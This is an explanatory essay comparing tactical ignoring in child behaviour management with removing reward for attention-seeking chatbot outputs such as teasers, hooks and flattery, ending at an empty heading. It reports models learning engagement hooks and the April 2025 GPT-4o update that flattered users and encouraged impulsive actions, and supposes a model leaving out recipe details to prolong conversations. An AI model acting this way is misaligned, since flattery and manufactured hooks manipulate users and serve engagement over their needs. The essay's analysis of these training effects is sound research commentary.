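# Tactical ignoring and language models: can withholding reward remove attention-seeking outputs?

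## Reinforcement in people and in model training

Tactical ignoring, also called planned ignoring, means deliberately withholding attention from a behaviour that attention keeps going. Parents and teachers use it on minor misbehaviour. *Tips for Redirecting your Attention*, a guide from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives the example of a child who tugs at a parent's shirt. Answering "Stop!" may make the tugging more likely, because a scolding is also attention. The CDC advises parents to look away, stay silent, and give attention back as soon as the misbehaviour ends. *Active Ignoring*, by the early years consultant Sue Sharp, lists shouting, whining, sulking and interrupting among the behaviours that suit this approach.

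Chatbots have a habit that looks similar. A user who asks how to descale a kettle may get a complete answer followed by an offer to share a trick that most people have never heard of. OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant on 16 March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a project that tests chatbots for undesirable patterns, tells its evaluator to look for the same thing, which it calls "cliffhangers". These include holding back information that the chatbot could have given at once.

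Parents who try ignoring a behaviour are usually warned that it tends to get worse at first, and that the child may try it again after it has stopped. Psychologists call the first effect an extinction burst and the second spontaneous recovery. If developers stop rewarding a language model for its teasers, do the teasers fade, do they first become more frequent, and do they come back? Answering this requires knowing what "rewarding" consists of for a child and for a model.

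### Behaviour and its consequences

Operant behaviour is behaviour whose frequency depends on its past consequences. The standard example in Oxford University Press' *Glossary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning, is a rat's lever-pressing, which is controlled by the food pellets that follow it. A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. It does not have to be pleasant or look like a reward to an observer, so a scolding can be a reinforcer.

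*From operant learning to arbitrarily applicable relational responding*, a review of research on machine psychology, divides operant learning into a cue, a response, and the consequence of that response. Reinforcement makes the response more likely when that cue is present, so a child may shout at home, where shouting has been rewarded, and sit quietly at school.

In punishment, something aversive follows a behaviour, and the behaviour typically declines. In extinction, the behaviour declines because it no longer produces the reinforcer, without anything unpleasant being added. Oxford University Press notes that the word "extinction" covers both the procedure and its result. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention*, a response to critics of therapy based on operant principles, gives behaviour analysts' stricter definition of the procedure, in which extinction ends the contingency between a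 response and its reinforcer, usually by no longer delivering the reinforcer. Ignoring a child therefore counts as extinction only if attention was what maintained the behaviour. Nationwide Children's Hospital's *Behavior Support* (2017), a handout for parents, omits this condition and uses "planned ignoring" and "extinction" as synonyms.

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described the basic demonstration of reinforcement in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957). A hungry pigeon stands in a closed box and pecks at a plastic disc on the wall. When the experimenter wires the disc to a food tray, each peck gives the bird about four seconds of access to grain, and even a single delivery raises the rate of pecking. When the experimenter disconnects the tray, the rate falls to its original level or below. The original level may be above zero, because pigeons sometimes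 peck at discs without getting grain.

Behaviour can take a long time to fade after reinforcement stops. Skinner's article describes a pigeon, from experiments by W. H. Morse and R. J. Herrnstein at Harvard, that had come to peck 900 times for each delivery of food. After long exposure to that ratio, it pecked 73,000 times in the first four and a half hours with the food tray disconnected. In general, behaviour that has been reinforced only occasionally persists longer without reinforcement than behaviour that has been reinforced every time. Skinner was also cautious about punishment, whose result he called "much more complex" than that of reinforcement.

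### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write an answer, the software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, usually billions of numbers that training adjusts. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over outputs for each input, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy.

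Training normally starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make each next token in a large amount of text slightly more probable. Nobody scores the model's outputs at this stage. But the text includes newsletters, advertisements and video descriptions, so a model can produce a teaser before anyone has rewarded it for one.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next and uses the same next-token method on a much smaller set of example conversations, which people wrote or selected to show how an assistant should answer. If many of the example answers end with an offer to say more, the model will tend to end its answers that way too. In that case, the model learned the habit by imitation, so there is no reinforcer to withhold.

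Model training uses reward in the reinforcement learning stage. For each prompt, the training software samples one or more answers, called rollouts, from the current model, and each rollout receives a score. Sometimes a fixed rule sets the score, such as a program that checks the final number against the known solution of a maths problem. For qualities such as tone or helpfulness, developers often use a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and can then score millions of answers that no person has read. If the people who compared the answers slightly preferred those with a teaser, the reward model will probably give such answers higher scores too.

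Training changes the model according to how each rollout's reward compares with a reference level, called the baseline. The rollout's reward minus the baseline is its advantage. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) analyses a widely used method in which the baseline is the average reward of all the rollouts from one prompt. An older method trains a separate network to estimate the baseline. Suppose the software samples eight attempts at a maths problem, scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, and finds two correct. The baseline is 0.25, so the correct attempts have an advantage of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. A gradient step then adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens of above-average rollouts more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable.

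If all the rollouts for a prompt earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the scores from that prompt don't change the model, however high they are. When the score arrives only at the end of an answer, every token in the answer gets the same advantage. Mishra and colleagues call this a failure of credit assignment, because training reinforces the filler around a correct step as much as the step itself. A teaser at the end of an excellent answer is likewise reinforced along with the answer, but a teaser at the end of a poor answer is discouraged along with it, and over many rollouts these effects tend to cancel. Teasers become steadily more common only if answers with them score higher than comparable answers without them.

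Many training runs also include a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning began. It is meant to stop the policy from drifting into strange text that the reward model overrates. Some developers leave the penalty out, but where it is used, it pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour throughout the run, regardless of the reward.

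### A borrowed vocabulary

The two sets of terms resemble each other because they share a history. Around the turn of the twentieth century, Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a cord or pushing a pole. Over repeated trials, the cats stopped making useless movements and made the successful ones sooner. He concluded that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur in the same situation and those followed by discomfort less likely, which he called the law of effect. The word "reinforcement" seems to have entered the study of animal learning with the 1927 English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work. Skinner dropped Thorndike's references to satisfaction and described only what an observer could count. In the late 1970s Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton, two founders of reinforcement learning as a branch of computer science, took up A. Harry Klopf's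 proposal that individual neurons follow a law of effect.

Harvard University's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models* also traces reinforcement from rats in Skinner's boxes to present-day chatbots. The comparison is fair as a description of the procedure, because in both cases somebody arranges for consequences to follow some outputs and not others, and the favoured outputs become more common. But the law of effect states only that result, which quite different mechanisms can produce. Natural selection also makes successful variants more common, but nobody expects it to produce the kind of outburst that can follow when a person's reward is withdrawn.

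A reward in model training differs from the grain given to a pigeon. The pigeon sees and eats the grain, which reinforces pecking only while the pigeon is hungry. The training reward is a number used to calculate weight updates. It normally doesn't appear in the text the model processes, and its effect doesn't depend on anything like hunger. Some training rewards also aren't reinforcers in the psychologist's sense, because a reinforcer by definition makes a behaviour more frequent, and a reward given equally to every rollout in a group doesn't do that.

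Another difference is that the persistence of the pigeon that pecked 73,000 times depended on how rarely pecking had been rewarded, whereas a gradient step keeps no separate record of how often teasers were rewarded earlier in training. The step uses the current weights, the current rollouts and their scores, and in most software a short running average of recent steps. Past rewards could still matter through their effect on the weights, and two models that produce teasers equally often may differ in other respects. History effects are therefore possible in a model, but researchers would have to demonstrate them, because the shared word "reinforcement" is not evidence for them. The same is true of the extinction burst, which the law of effect does not predict even for pigeons.

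### Three timescales

A parent who ignores a child today deals with the same child tomorrow, and the child learns continuously. Changes in a language model's behavior happen on three different timescales, which are easy to confuse.

The shortest timescale is a single conversation. In ordinary use, the model's weights stay fixed throughout. Its answers still change because each one depends on all the text so far, so replying "yes, tell me!" to a teaser can lead to different answers than ignoring it. Neither response changes the model for the next user unless the developer later trains on the conversation. Memory features do not change the weights either, since they typically work by storing text and inserting it into later conversations.

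Each step of a training run changes the model's weights slightly, and a run may take hundreds or thousands of steps. The closest counterpart to extinction occurs when an output that used to earn extra reward stops earning it during the run. Researchers can then measure how often the output appears after each further step. Whether the model shows an extinction burst depends on how that frequency changes over those steps.

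The longest timescale is the succession of models, though even this has become rather short. OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026, announced GPT-5.3 Instant on 3 March, issued the update against teasers 13 days later, and was revising the style of GPT-5.5 Instant by 28 May. A new model may come with new pretraining, new example conversations and a new reward model. If teasers disappear from one model and appear in the next, the developer may just have trained a different network on data that favours them, though the result may look like spontaneous recovery.

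A product can also change without any learning. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational through what it called a system prompt update. A system prompt is the instructions that the developer places before every conversation, and editing it does not change the model's weights. In April 2025 the company replaced an overly agreeable version of GPT-4o with an earlier one, which parents cannot do with a child. The note of 16 March 2026 does not specify which method OpenAI used to reduce teasers, so their decline in ChatGPT cannot by itself count as a case of extinction.

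### The running example

In an invented example, a model ends 10% of its answers with a teaser after supervised fine-tuning. Its developers freeze a copy as the reference model and begin reinforcement learning with a reward model that, unknown to them, gives teasers a small bonus. By the end of the run, the model adds a teaser to 80% of its answers. To keep the arithmetic simple, the teaser rate is the same for every prompt, and answers are equally good with or without the teaser.

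In a simple example, a plain answer earns a reward of 1 and an answer with a teaser earns 1.2. Early in the run, a typical group of ten rollouts contains one teaser. The average reward is 1.02, so the rollout with the teaser has an advantage of +0.18 and the other nine have −0.02 each. Every such group makes teasers slightly more probable. When the rate reaches 80%, a typical group contains eight teasers and the average reward is 1.16. Each rollout with a teaser then has an advantage of only +0.04, and the two plain ones have −0.16 each. The bonus is still 0.2, but the average reward, which serves as the baseline, now includes 0.16 of it.

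The developers then notice the teasers and try to remove them. They could use bonus removal, which corrects the reward model so that answers score the same with or without a teaser. They could use zero reward, which gives nothing to any answer that contains a teaser, even if the rest is good. Or they could apply a penalty, which subtracts from the answer's score. In everyday speech, all three might be called "no longer rewarding teasers", but a good answer with a teaser earns 1 under bonus removal and 0 under zero reward. The reference model still produces teasers 10% of the time, so a KL penalty pulls the policy towards that rate rather than towards zero.

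## When ignoring a behaviour counts as extinction

Of the three remedies for teasers, only bonus removal closely matches behaviour analysts' definition of extinction. In extinction, a response can still occur but no longer produces its reinforcer, and it falls towards its level before learning. Skinner discovered this by accident when a pellet dispenser jammed while he was out of the laboratory. The jam served as the extinction procedure, and the curve of the rat's unrewarded lever presses showed the outcome.

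A parent can appear to follow the extinction procedure without reducing the behaviour. If a girl whines as much as ever after her parents have ignored the whining for a month, probably either attention wasn't maintaining it or someone is still giving her attention for it. A behaviour can also decline for reasons other than extinction.

In punishment, a behaviour still produces the reinforcer but also has an aversive consequence. *Context-induced relapse after extinction versus punishment* describes the laboratory version, in which an animal's response still produces food or a drug but now also produces a foot shock.

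Extinction requires a behaviour to occur and go unrewarded, whereas forgetting requires only time without practice. A boy whose grandmother gave him sweets for whining may lose the habit during a year abroad, but this isn't extinction if he never whined without getting sweets.

In satiation, the behaviour still produces the reinforcer, but the reinforcer temporarily loses its power because the individual has had plenty of it. A child who has just had an hour of her father's undivided attention may not bother to interrupt him, though interrupting would still work. The 2026 study *Relative reinforcer efficacy and persistence in extinction are significantly correlated* treated satiation as a separate variable, beginning extinction with some participants after they had consumed as much of the reinforcer as they wanted and with others when they had consumed little.

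Differential reinforcement combines extinction with a reward for a different behaviour. A teacher who ignores pupils when they call out, but calls on them when they raise their hands, is using extinction for the calling out and reinforcement for the hand-raising.

These distinctions also apply to the remedies for teasers. Removing the bonus only stops a teaser from earning extra reward. A penalty is closer to punishment. So is giving the whole answer zero reward, because that takes away what the rest of the answer would have earned, much as a parent might cancel an outing because a child whined in the car.

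### The argument behind tactical ignoring

Tactical ignoring rests on four claims about a particular person and a particular behaviour:

1. Attention maintains the behaviour.
2. The people around can withhold that attention.
3. Nobody else supplies it.
4. The person has a better way to get it.

If all of these are true, the behaviour is no longer rewarded and a more acceptable one replaces it. Ayllon and Michael, in *The Psychiatric Nurse as a Behavioral Engineer* (1959), described a case that went roughly like this. Lucille, a patient at a Canadian psychiatric hospital, had walked into the nurses' office about 16 times a day for two years. The nurses had told her not to, led her out by the hand and sometimes pushed her back into the ward, all of which gave her attention. Ayllon asked them to stop reacting and just count her visits. By the seventh week she was coming in about twice a day.

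The argument fails most badly when attention is not the reinforcer. Suppose a boy shouts whenever his teacher hands out a worksheet, because shouting has usually got him out of the work. If the teacher ignores him and turns to the other pupils, he escapes the work again, so she is rewarding the shouting without meaning to. Extinction here would require that shouting no longer end the task, so she would have to keep calmly presenting the worksheet. If his shouting gets worse after she starts to ignore it, she can't tell from the increase alone whether it is a temporary burst or whether ignoring him is rewarding it.

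For some people, being left alone is the reward. *Assessment and treatment of social avoidance* examined problem behaviour that ended social contact. The researchers tried several ways of making contact less unpleasant for three of their subjects, but only extinction combined with rewards for an alternative behaviour reliably reduced the problem behaviour and increased social interaction. When someone misbehaves to avoid company, extinction means staying with them, which is the opposite of ignoring them.

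Attention can also be hard to withhold. Parents who ignore whining still have to step in when a child hits his sister. *The Relation between Parental Locus of Control and Willingness to Implement Parent Management Training Strategies*, a 2024 study, describes time-out as the usual response to aggression, in which the parent moves the child somewhere else, stops the activity, and withholds attention until the child is calm. Adults also sometimes fail to ignore minor misbehaviour. In *Back to Basics*, a review of classroom management, Gable, Hester and colleagues (2009) warn that occasional lapses act as intermittent reinforcement, which makes the behaviour more persistent than before.

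Sometimes another person supplies the attention that staff withhold. Helen, another patient in Ayllon and Michael's study, talked constantly about her illegitimate child and about men she said were pursuing her. The nurses began to ignore this talk and to respond when she spoke about anything else, and its share of the behaviour they recorded fell from 91% to less than 25%. In the ninth week it rose sharply again. Helen had been seeing a social worker who listened to her stories, and she told one of the nurses that she would go back to the social worker because the nurse wasn't listening. Ayllon and Michael called this "bootleg reinforcement", and they also traced some of it to a visiting employee and to volunteers who came to entertain the patients. Classmates also provide it when they laugh at a pupil's jokes that the teacher ignores.

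Ignoring is risky when the person has no better way to get attention. Dotty, a violent patient at the same hospital, spent part of her time sitting or lying on the dayroom floor, where she didn't fight. For four weeks the nurses gave her attention both for being on the floor and for approaching them to talk, and she attacked one person. For the next four weeks they ignored her on the floor but still responded when she approached. She approached them less often and made eight attacks, after which the nurses went back to restraining her. Ayllon and Michael concluded that approaching the nurses was a poor choice of alternative, because a patient who is lying on the floor can't easily walk up to a nurse.

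### How to find the maintaining reinforcer

Ignoring a behaviour can help, do nothing or make matters worse, depending on what maintains it. To find out which applies, behaviour analysts developed the functional analysis, in which they vary the consequences of the behaviour and count how often it occurs. Hanley and colleagues (2014) define a functional analysis as measuring the behaviour in at least a test condition, which contains the suspected cause, and a control condition, which lacks it.

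A common version of functional analysis uses several short sessions in a room with toys. In the attention condition, the adult pretends to be busy with paperwork and reacts only when the child misbehaves, saying something like "Don't do that, you're going to hurt yourself." In the demand condition, the adult sets tasks and gives the child a break each time the behaviour occurs. In a third condition, the child is alone while observers watch through a one-way window. In the control condition, the child has toys and company, and nobody asks the child to do anything. The order varies so that tiredness or mood doesn't always affect the same condition.

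If a girl screams 14 times in an average attention session, twice in a demand session, and hardly at all when she is alone or playing, attention is very probably the reinforcer, and ignoring the screams is a sensible treatment. If the 14 screams had come in the demand sessions, ignoring them would be a mistake.

Behaviour that stays frequent when the person is alone probably doesn't depend on other people's reactions. *Problem Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement* (Iwata, 2016), a set of lecture slides, describes behaviour that produces its own reinforcing consequences. One example is a craftsman who spends a week making an object, where each finished part helps to keep the work going. Scratching an itch is a more familiar case, and ignoring someone who scratches doesn't stop the relief.

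The clearest evidence that extinction must match the behaviour's reinforcer comes from *What makes extinction work* (Iwata and colleagues, 1994). The study involved three children with developmental delays who injured themselves. One child's self-injury brought attention, another's brought escape from tasks, and the third's produced a sensation. The researchers tested different forms of extinction in an ABAB design, which alternates between baseline and treatment twice, so a real effect should appear, disappear and appear again. Extinction worked only when it blocked the reinforcer that the functional analysis had identified. Withholding attention was therefore the right treatment for only one of the children, although all three behaved in outwardly similar ways.

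This mismatch is unlikely to be rare. Matson, Sipes and colleagues reviewed 173 studies in *Behaviors and corresponding functions addressed via functional assessment* and found that the most common functions of both self-injury and aggression were attention and escape from demands. These two functions call for opposite responses from a carer tempted to walk away. The studies mostly concern severe behaviour, so they don't show how often an ordinary child's whining is a bid for attention.

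Hanley and colleagues cite a count of at least 435 studies of functional analysis up to 2012, and Melanson and Fahmie (2023), in *Functional analysis of problem behavior*, gathered 1,333 further results from about the following decade. But few parents or teachers have time to run a functional analysis, and many guess the function from what usually happens after the behaviour. The corresponding test for a language model would take little effort. A developer could give the reward model pairs of answers that differ only in whether they end with a teaser, and compare the scores.

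### What the trials found

The early trials were small. *The elimination of tantrum behavior by extinction procedures* (Williams, 1959) is a one-page report on one child's tantrums. Ayllon and Michael worked with 19 patients and more than 100 nurses, and most successful changes took 6 to 11 weeks. They had no control group, and the nurses who gave the treatment also recorded the results. Lucille's improvement is convincing mainly because her habit had lasted two years and then faded within weeks. Helen's relapse is also informative because it came when an outsider began to reward the old talk.

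In the early 1960s, Montrose Wolf and colleagues treated a young autistic boy who was at risk of losing his sight because he wouldn't wear his glasses. They used extinction for his tantrums and gradually rewarded him for wearing the glasses. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* quotes his mother's report six months later that he still wore them and no longer had tantrums. Because the treatments were combined, it is impossible to say how much the extinction contributed.

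In *Rules, Praise, and Ignoring*, Madsen and colleagues (1968) studied two second-graders and one kindergarten child who had a record of misbehaving. To separate the effects of rules, ignoring and approval, they measured a baseline, then had the teachers introduce classroom rules, then also ignore misbehaviour, then also show approval for good behaviour. In the second-grade class they later returned to the original conditions to check that the changes came from the teacher's behaviour. Rules alone did little. Ignoring gave inconsistent results, but ignoring together with approval was very effective. Madsen and colleagues concluded that approval was probably the key. In related work with first-graders, the more often the teacher told the children to sit down, the more they stood up, and she had to praise them for sitting to keep them in their seats.

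The study had only three children, too few to establish how often ignoring alone will work, and later research hasn't shown that it works reliably on its own. Gable and colleagues examined about 50 sources from the 1960s onwards and judged the evidence on planned ignoring "somewhat equivocal". They cite a 1969 classroom study in which some pupils became more disruptive even though the teacher combined ignoring with praise. They advise pairing ignoring with rewards for behaviour that the pupil can't do while misbehaving and, if this fails, investigating the function of the misbehaviour.

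Ignoring has a more consistent record at bedtime, perhaps because parents control most of the attention available at night. In 1990, researchers tested extinction together with consistent bedtime cues on seven infants who woke at night. They staggered the start of treatment so that if each infant improved after starting, age would be an unlikely explanation. All seven woke less often and for less time, and the gains remained two years later. Many parents now use a gentler version, which *Behavioral intervention for sleep problems in childhood*, a Brazilian randomised trial, describes in detail. Mothers ignored protests for five minutes at a time on the first nights and for ten minutes some nights later. Between these periods they looked in for 15 to 60 seconds and, if necessary, said something like "I'm here, go to sleep."

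Parenting programmes for daytime behaviour typically teach ignoring as half of "differential attention", in which parents also give plenty of attention to behaviour they want. *Guided Self-help Teletherapy for Behavioural Difficulties in Children with Epilepsy* (2021) describes a mother who told her daughter in advance that she would stop answering repetitive questions. The girl soon began to answer them herself. When the mother ignored her calls from the sofa, the girl switched to singing, then gave up. But the mother also praised the girl for letting her leave the room and set aside time for each of her two daughters, so the case can't show what ignoring would have done alone. Larger trials have the same limitation when they test a whole programme, because they can show that the programme works but not whether ignoring would work without the rest of it.

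### Distress, and a kinder procedure

Some autistic people and their advocates object to planned ignoring even where it works. One activist quoted in *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* wrote that extinction disregards trauma and can cause it. The article, whose authors include behaviour analysts, parents and autistic people, replies that existing research doesn't show this, but admits that most studies never looked for trauma. The main review it cites, of treatments for self-injury, counted only extinction bursts and aggression. The lack of evidence for trauma therefore doesn't show that ignoring is harmless.

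There is some evidence of milder distress. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD*, a 2020 review, found signs that children with ADHD react more emotionally than others when an expected reward does not come. It rates the evidence as limited and recommends that therapists warn parents about the emotional effects of ignoring. Whether the distress is justified depends partly on how much the behaviour harms the child. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* accepts that a child who is malnourished from refusing food may need a form of extinction in which refusal no longer ends the meal, but suggests avoiding it for a healthy child who is just a picky eater.

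Another complaint is that adults ignore children when the theory gives them no reason to. If a boy screams for a toy, extinction requires only that screaming doesn't get him the toy. Yet Tarbox, Tarbox and colleagues (2023), in *Kind Extinction*, observe that many practitioners also withhold attention in such cases. They tested a procedure in which the clinician keeps giving attention, with four autistic children aged three and four whose tantrums appeared to get them out of work or get them preferred items. In baseline sessions, both tantrums and polite requests brought a break with the item. During kind extinction, only requests and cooperation did. When a child had a tantrum, the clinician offered comfort, such as a hand to hold and the words "Cleaning up can feel really hard," but carried on with the task and kept the toy.

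| Child | Tantrums per minute, baseline | During kind extinction | Two to four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Ingrid | 1.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Gilbert | 1.17 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Mildred | 1.09 | 0.13 | 0 |

All four children also made more requests. Requests had already earned a break during the baseline, so introducing that reward can't by itself explain the improvement. The three parents and three staff members who rated the procedure all preferred it to ordinary extinction, though one staff member was unsure whether the attention had made tantrums worse.

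The trial did not compare kind extinction with ordinary extinction, so it can't show which works faster. Nor did Tarbox and colleagues measure the children's distress, which was the reason for being kind. Agnes's functional assessment used only a questionnaire, and the tests for the other three children combined escape and toys without ruling out attention. But the results largely rule out attention as the cause. Every tantrum brought warm attention, so if attention had been maintaining the tantrums, they should have continued.

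The procedure doesn't carry over to a child who screams for attention, because comforting the child would reinforce the screaming. Tarbox and colleagues suggest that an adult might briefly and kindly tell such a child that attention has to wait, then say nothing more until the screaming stops. They acknowledge that even this would give the child a little of the attention that maintains the screaming.

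## Attention-seeking outputs and what rewards them

A chatbot's teaser, like a child's scream, can look the same whatever keeps it going. Two models may both end a reply with "There's one mistake almost everybody makes…", one because training rewarded such lines and the other because the developer requested them in the system prompt. There is a reward to withhold only in the first case.

### Form and function

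An attention-seeking output is text from a model that draws attention or prolongs the conversation beyond what the user's request calls for. The definition is based on the form of the text, so anyone with a transcript can apply it. It covers teasers and other cliffhangers. It also covers open loops, which leave a topic unfinished for another day, as in "Remind me to tell you about…", an example from *EUDAIMONIA*. Other examples are appeals to guilt, such as answering a user's good night with "Leaving already?", and flattery, which is praise out of proportion to what the user wrote.

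Under a functional definition, an output is attention-seeking if training reinforced it because it held people's attention, for example by giving higher rewards to answers that users replied to.

An output can fit one definition without fitting the other. Teasers that a model learned by imitating newsletters fit only the first. Suppose instead that a developer rewarded long conversations, and the model began leaving the oven temperature out of its recipes, so that users had to write back and ask. The omission would fit the second definition, because training would have reinforced it for holding attention. It would not fit the first, because a reader looking for hooks would see an ordinary recipe.

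Neither definition requires the model to want attention. If the reward had favoured answers that end with a haiku, the same training process would have produced haikus. Users who call a teaser needy may be accurately describing its effect on them, but neediness doesn't explain why the model learned to write it.

Follow-up questions are a good test of the formal definition because they always prolong the conversation. Suppose a parent asks how much fever medicine to give a child. "How much does she weigh?" isn't attention-seeking, since the dose depends on the answer. "Would you like me to write out the doses for the next two days?" is borderline because some parents would welcome the offer, but the answer is complete without it. "There's one thing parents get wrong with this medicine. Want to know what it is?" is clearly attention-seeking, and dangerous if the parent doesn't reply. OpenAI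 (2026) drew a similar line on 5 May, when it announced that GPT-5.5 Instant would ask "fewer unnecessary follow-up questions".

The functional definition is less help here. Training might have reinforced the question about the child's weight because it got replies, but the parent would still need to be asked. A developer therefore has to look at an ending's form when deciding whether to remove it. If it should be removed, the developer needs to know its function to choose a method.

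### Measuring hooks

*EUDAIMONIA* turns the formal definition into a checklist for "engagement hooks". A language model judge checks for eight patterns: cliffhangers, open loops, guilt about the user's absence, promises to be always available, invitations to come back, excitement that the user has turned up, suggestions to try something and report back, and more warmth than the request calls for. An output with any of these fails the check, unless the user asked for a chatty companion. Flattery has a separate checklist.

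The test prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, though about two-thirds have been rewritten. The researchers sent 969 prompts to each of 26 models, without a system prompt, and made 3,147 checks per model for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour. About one check in six concerned hooks. The overall failure rate ranged from 13.8% for Grok-4.7, which also had the lowest rate for hooks, to 67.3% for Grok-3. The researchers kept only checks that some earlier model had failed, so these figures don't estimate how common such behaviour is in everyday use.

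Language models vary in how well they identify hooks. Given the same answers, Claude Opus 4.6 found hooks in 49.3% of them and GPT-5.4 in 79.3%. People are more consistent, with pairs of annotators agreeing on 19 of 20 answers. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the annotators in 82.5% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in only 57.5%, so GPT-5.4's higher figure probably includes many endings that people wouldn't call hooks. A developer who used GPT-5.4's verdicts to penalise hooks would also train a model against those endings.

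Small changes in wording also matter. The researchers paraphrased two of the hook prompts three times each and compared six models' answers to the original and to each paraphrase. The verdict changed in 14 of the 36 comparisons. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Do such messages hold attention?

A line can have the form of a hook without keeping anyone in the conversation. To study what does go with long conversations, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reportedly suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as expressing romantic interest or claiming that the chatbot is sentient.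 For each code, the researchers then fitted this regression:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the message has the code, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (fraction of the conversation already over) + error

Exponentiating β₁ gives the ratio of how much conversation remains after messages with the code to how much remains after messages without it, at the same relative position. The ratio was above 2 for romantic interest from either the user or the chatbot. Conversations also tended to be longer when the chatbot claimed to be sentient or attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

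This ratio does not establish that romantic messages lengthen conversations. The regression compares messages at the same relative position, but halfway through, a conversation of 1,000 messages has 500 left and one of 20 has only 10. Any kind of message that is more common in long conversations will therefore get a high ratio, even if it did nothing to lengthen them. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for weeks may end up exchanging romantic messages. A few participants who do both could also account for much of the result.

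Moore and colleagues call their findings correlations and acknowledge that the sample is small and self-selected. The model that labelled the messages matched the majority of human annotators on 19 of 20 test messages for romantic interest from the chatbot, but did hardly better than chance for expressions of friendship from the chatbot. None of the 28 codes covers teasers, so the study can't show whether a cliffhanger keeps anyone talking.

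Even if an attention-seeking output lengthens a conversation, the longer conversation reinforces nothing in the model unless some record of it affects the reward.

### Where the reward could come from

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Users' reactions can influence training in more than one way.

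The most direct feedback signal is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which records approval rather than attention. Suppose 100 people receive a teaser. Thirty reply "yes, tell me", ten press thumbs-down in irritation, and two press thumbs-up. A reward based on the buttons would discourage the teaser, while a reward based on replies would encourage it.

Human raters can compare two answers to the same prompt without asking for the promised secret, so unlike users, they may never find out that it was dull. If they see an offer of more as helpful, their choices could explain the bonus in the running example. This is plausible, but OpenAI's account includes no measurements of how raters respond to teasers.

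Before a launch, OpenAI tests a candidate model with a small number of users and examines their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and their "usage patterns". The results don't change the candidate's weights, but they help the company decide whether to release it. If candidates with more teasers get more use and therefore tend to be chosen, teasers could become more common from one release to the next even if training never rewards them. Correcting the reward model would not stop this, so the company would have to give less weight to usage when it chooses between candidates.

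A habit can also persist through imitation after its original reward is gone. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on example answers written by people or by existing models. If an older model learned to write teasers through reinforcement and then wrote some of these examples, its successor could learn to write teasers without ever being rewarded for one.

User behaviour may also train one part of a product and not another. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company continuously trained GPT-5's router on signals that included when users switched models. The router chose which model would answer a question but did not write the answer, so this is not evidence that the same signals rewarded teasers.

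Some researchers nevertheless argue that chatbots are optimised to hold attention. For *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people in the United States who used chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks and drifted into personal conversations, and some continued despite worrying about dependence. The interviews show what using these products is like, but they can't show what the developers rewarded. Moore and colleagues note that developers often deny optimising for time spent.

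### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

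An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.1 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs data score the flattering answer 0.3 higher. If the thumbs data have a fifth of the primary signal's weight, they add 0.06 in favour of flattery, and the candid answer still leads by 0.04. If they have half its weight, they add 0.15, and the flattering answer leads by 0.05, even though the primary signal hasn't changed and nobody has decided to reward flattery.

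OpenAI reports that its standard evaluations before the launch looked good and that users in the product test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch checks, and it released the update. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

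How much the thumbs data contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update also included changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reported no comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs signal. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that using product tests or thumbs data as feedback will drive sycophancy to an absurd level. One episode can't establish that, particularly since the effect should depend on how heavily the signal is weighted. The reinforcer also seems to have been approval rather than attention, so GPT-4o's flattery was attention-seeking in form but not clearly in function.

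On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects of the model's flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Changing the instructions and then replacing the weights did not withhold a reward from the model that had learned to flatter, so the episode is evidence about how such a habit can arise, but not about whether withholding reward would extinguish it.

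### The ChatGPT teasers of early 2026

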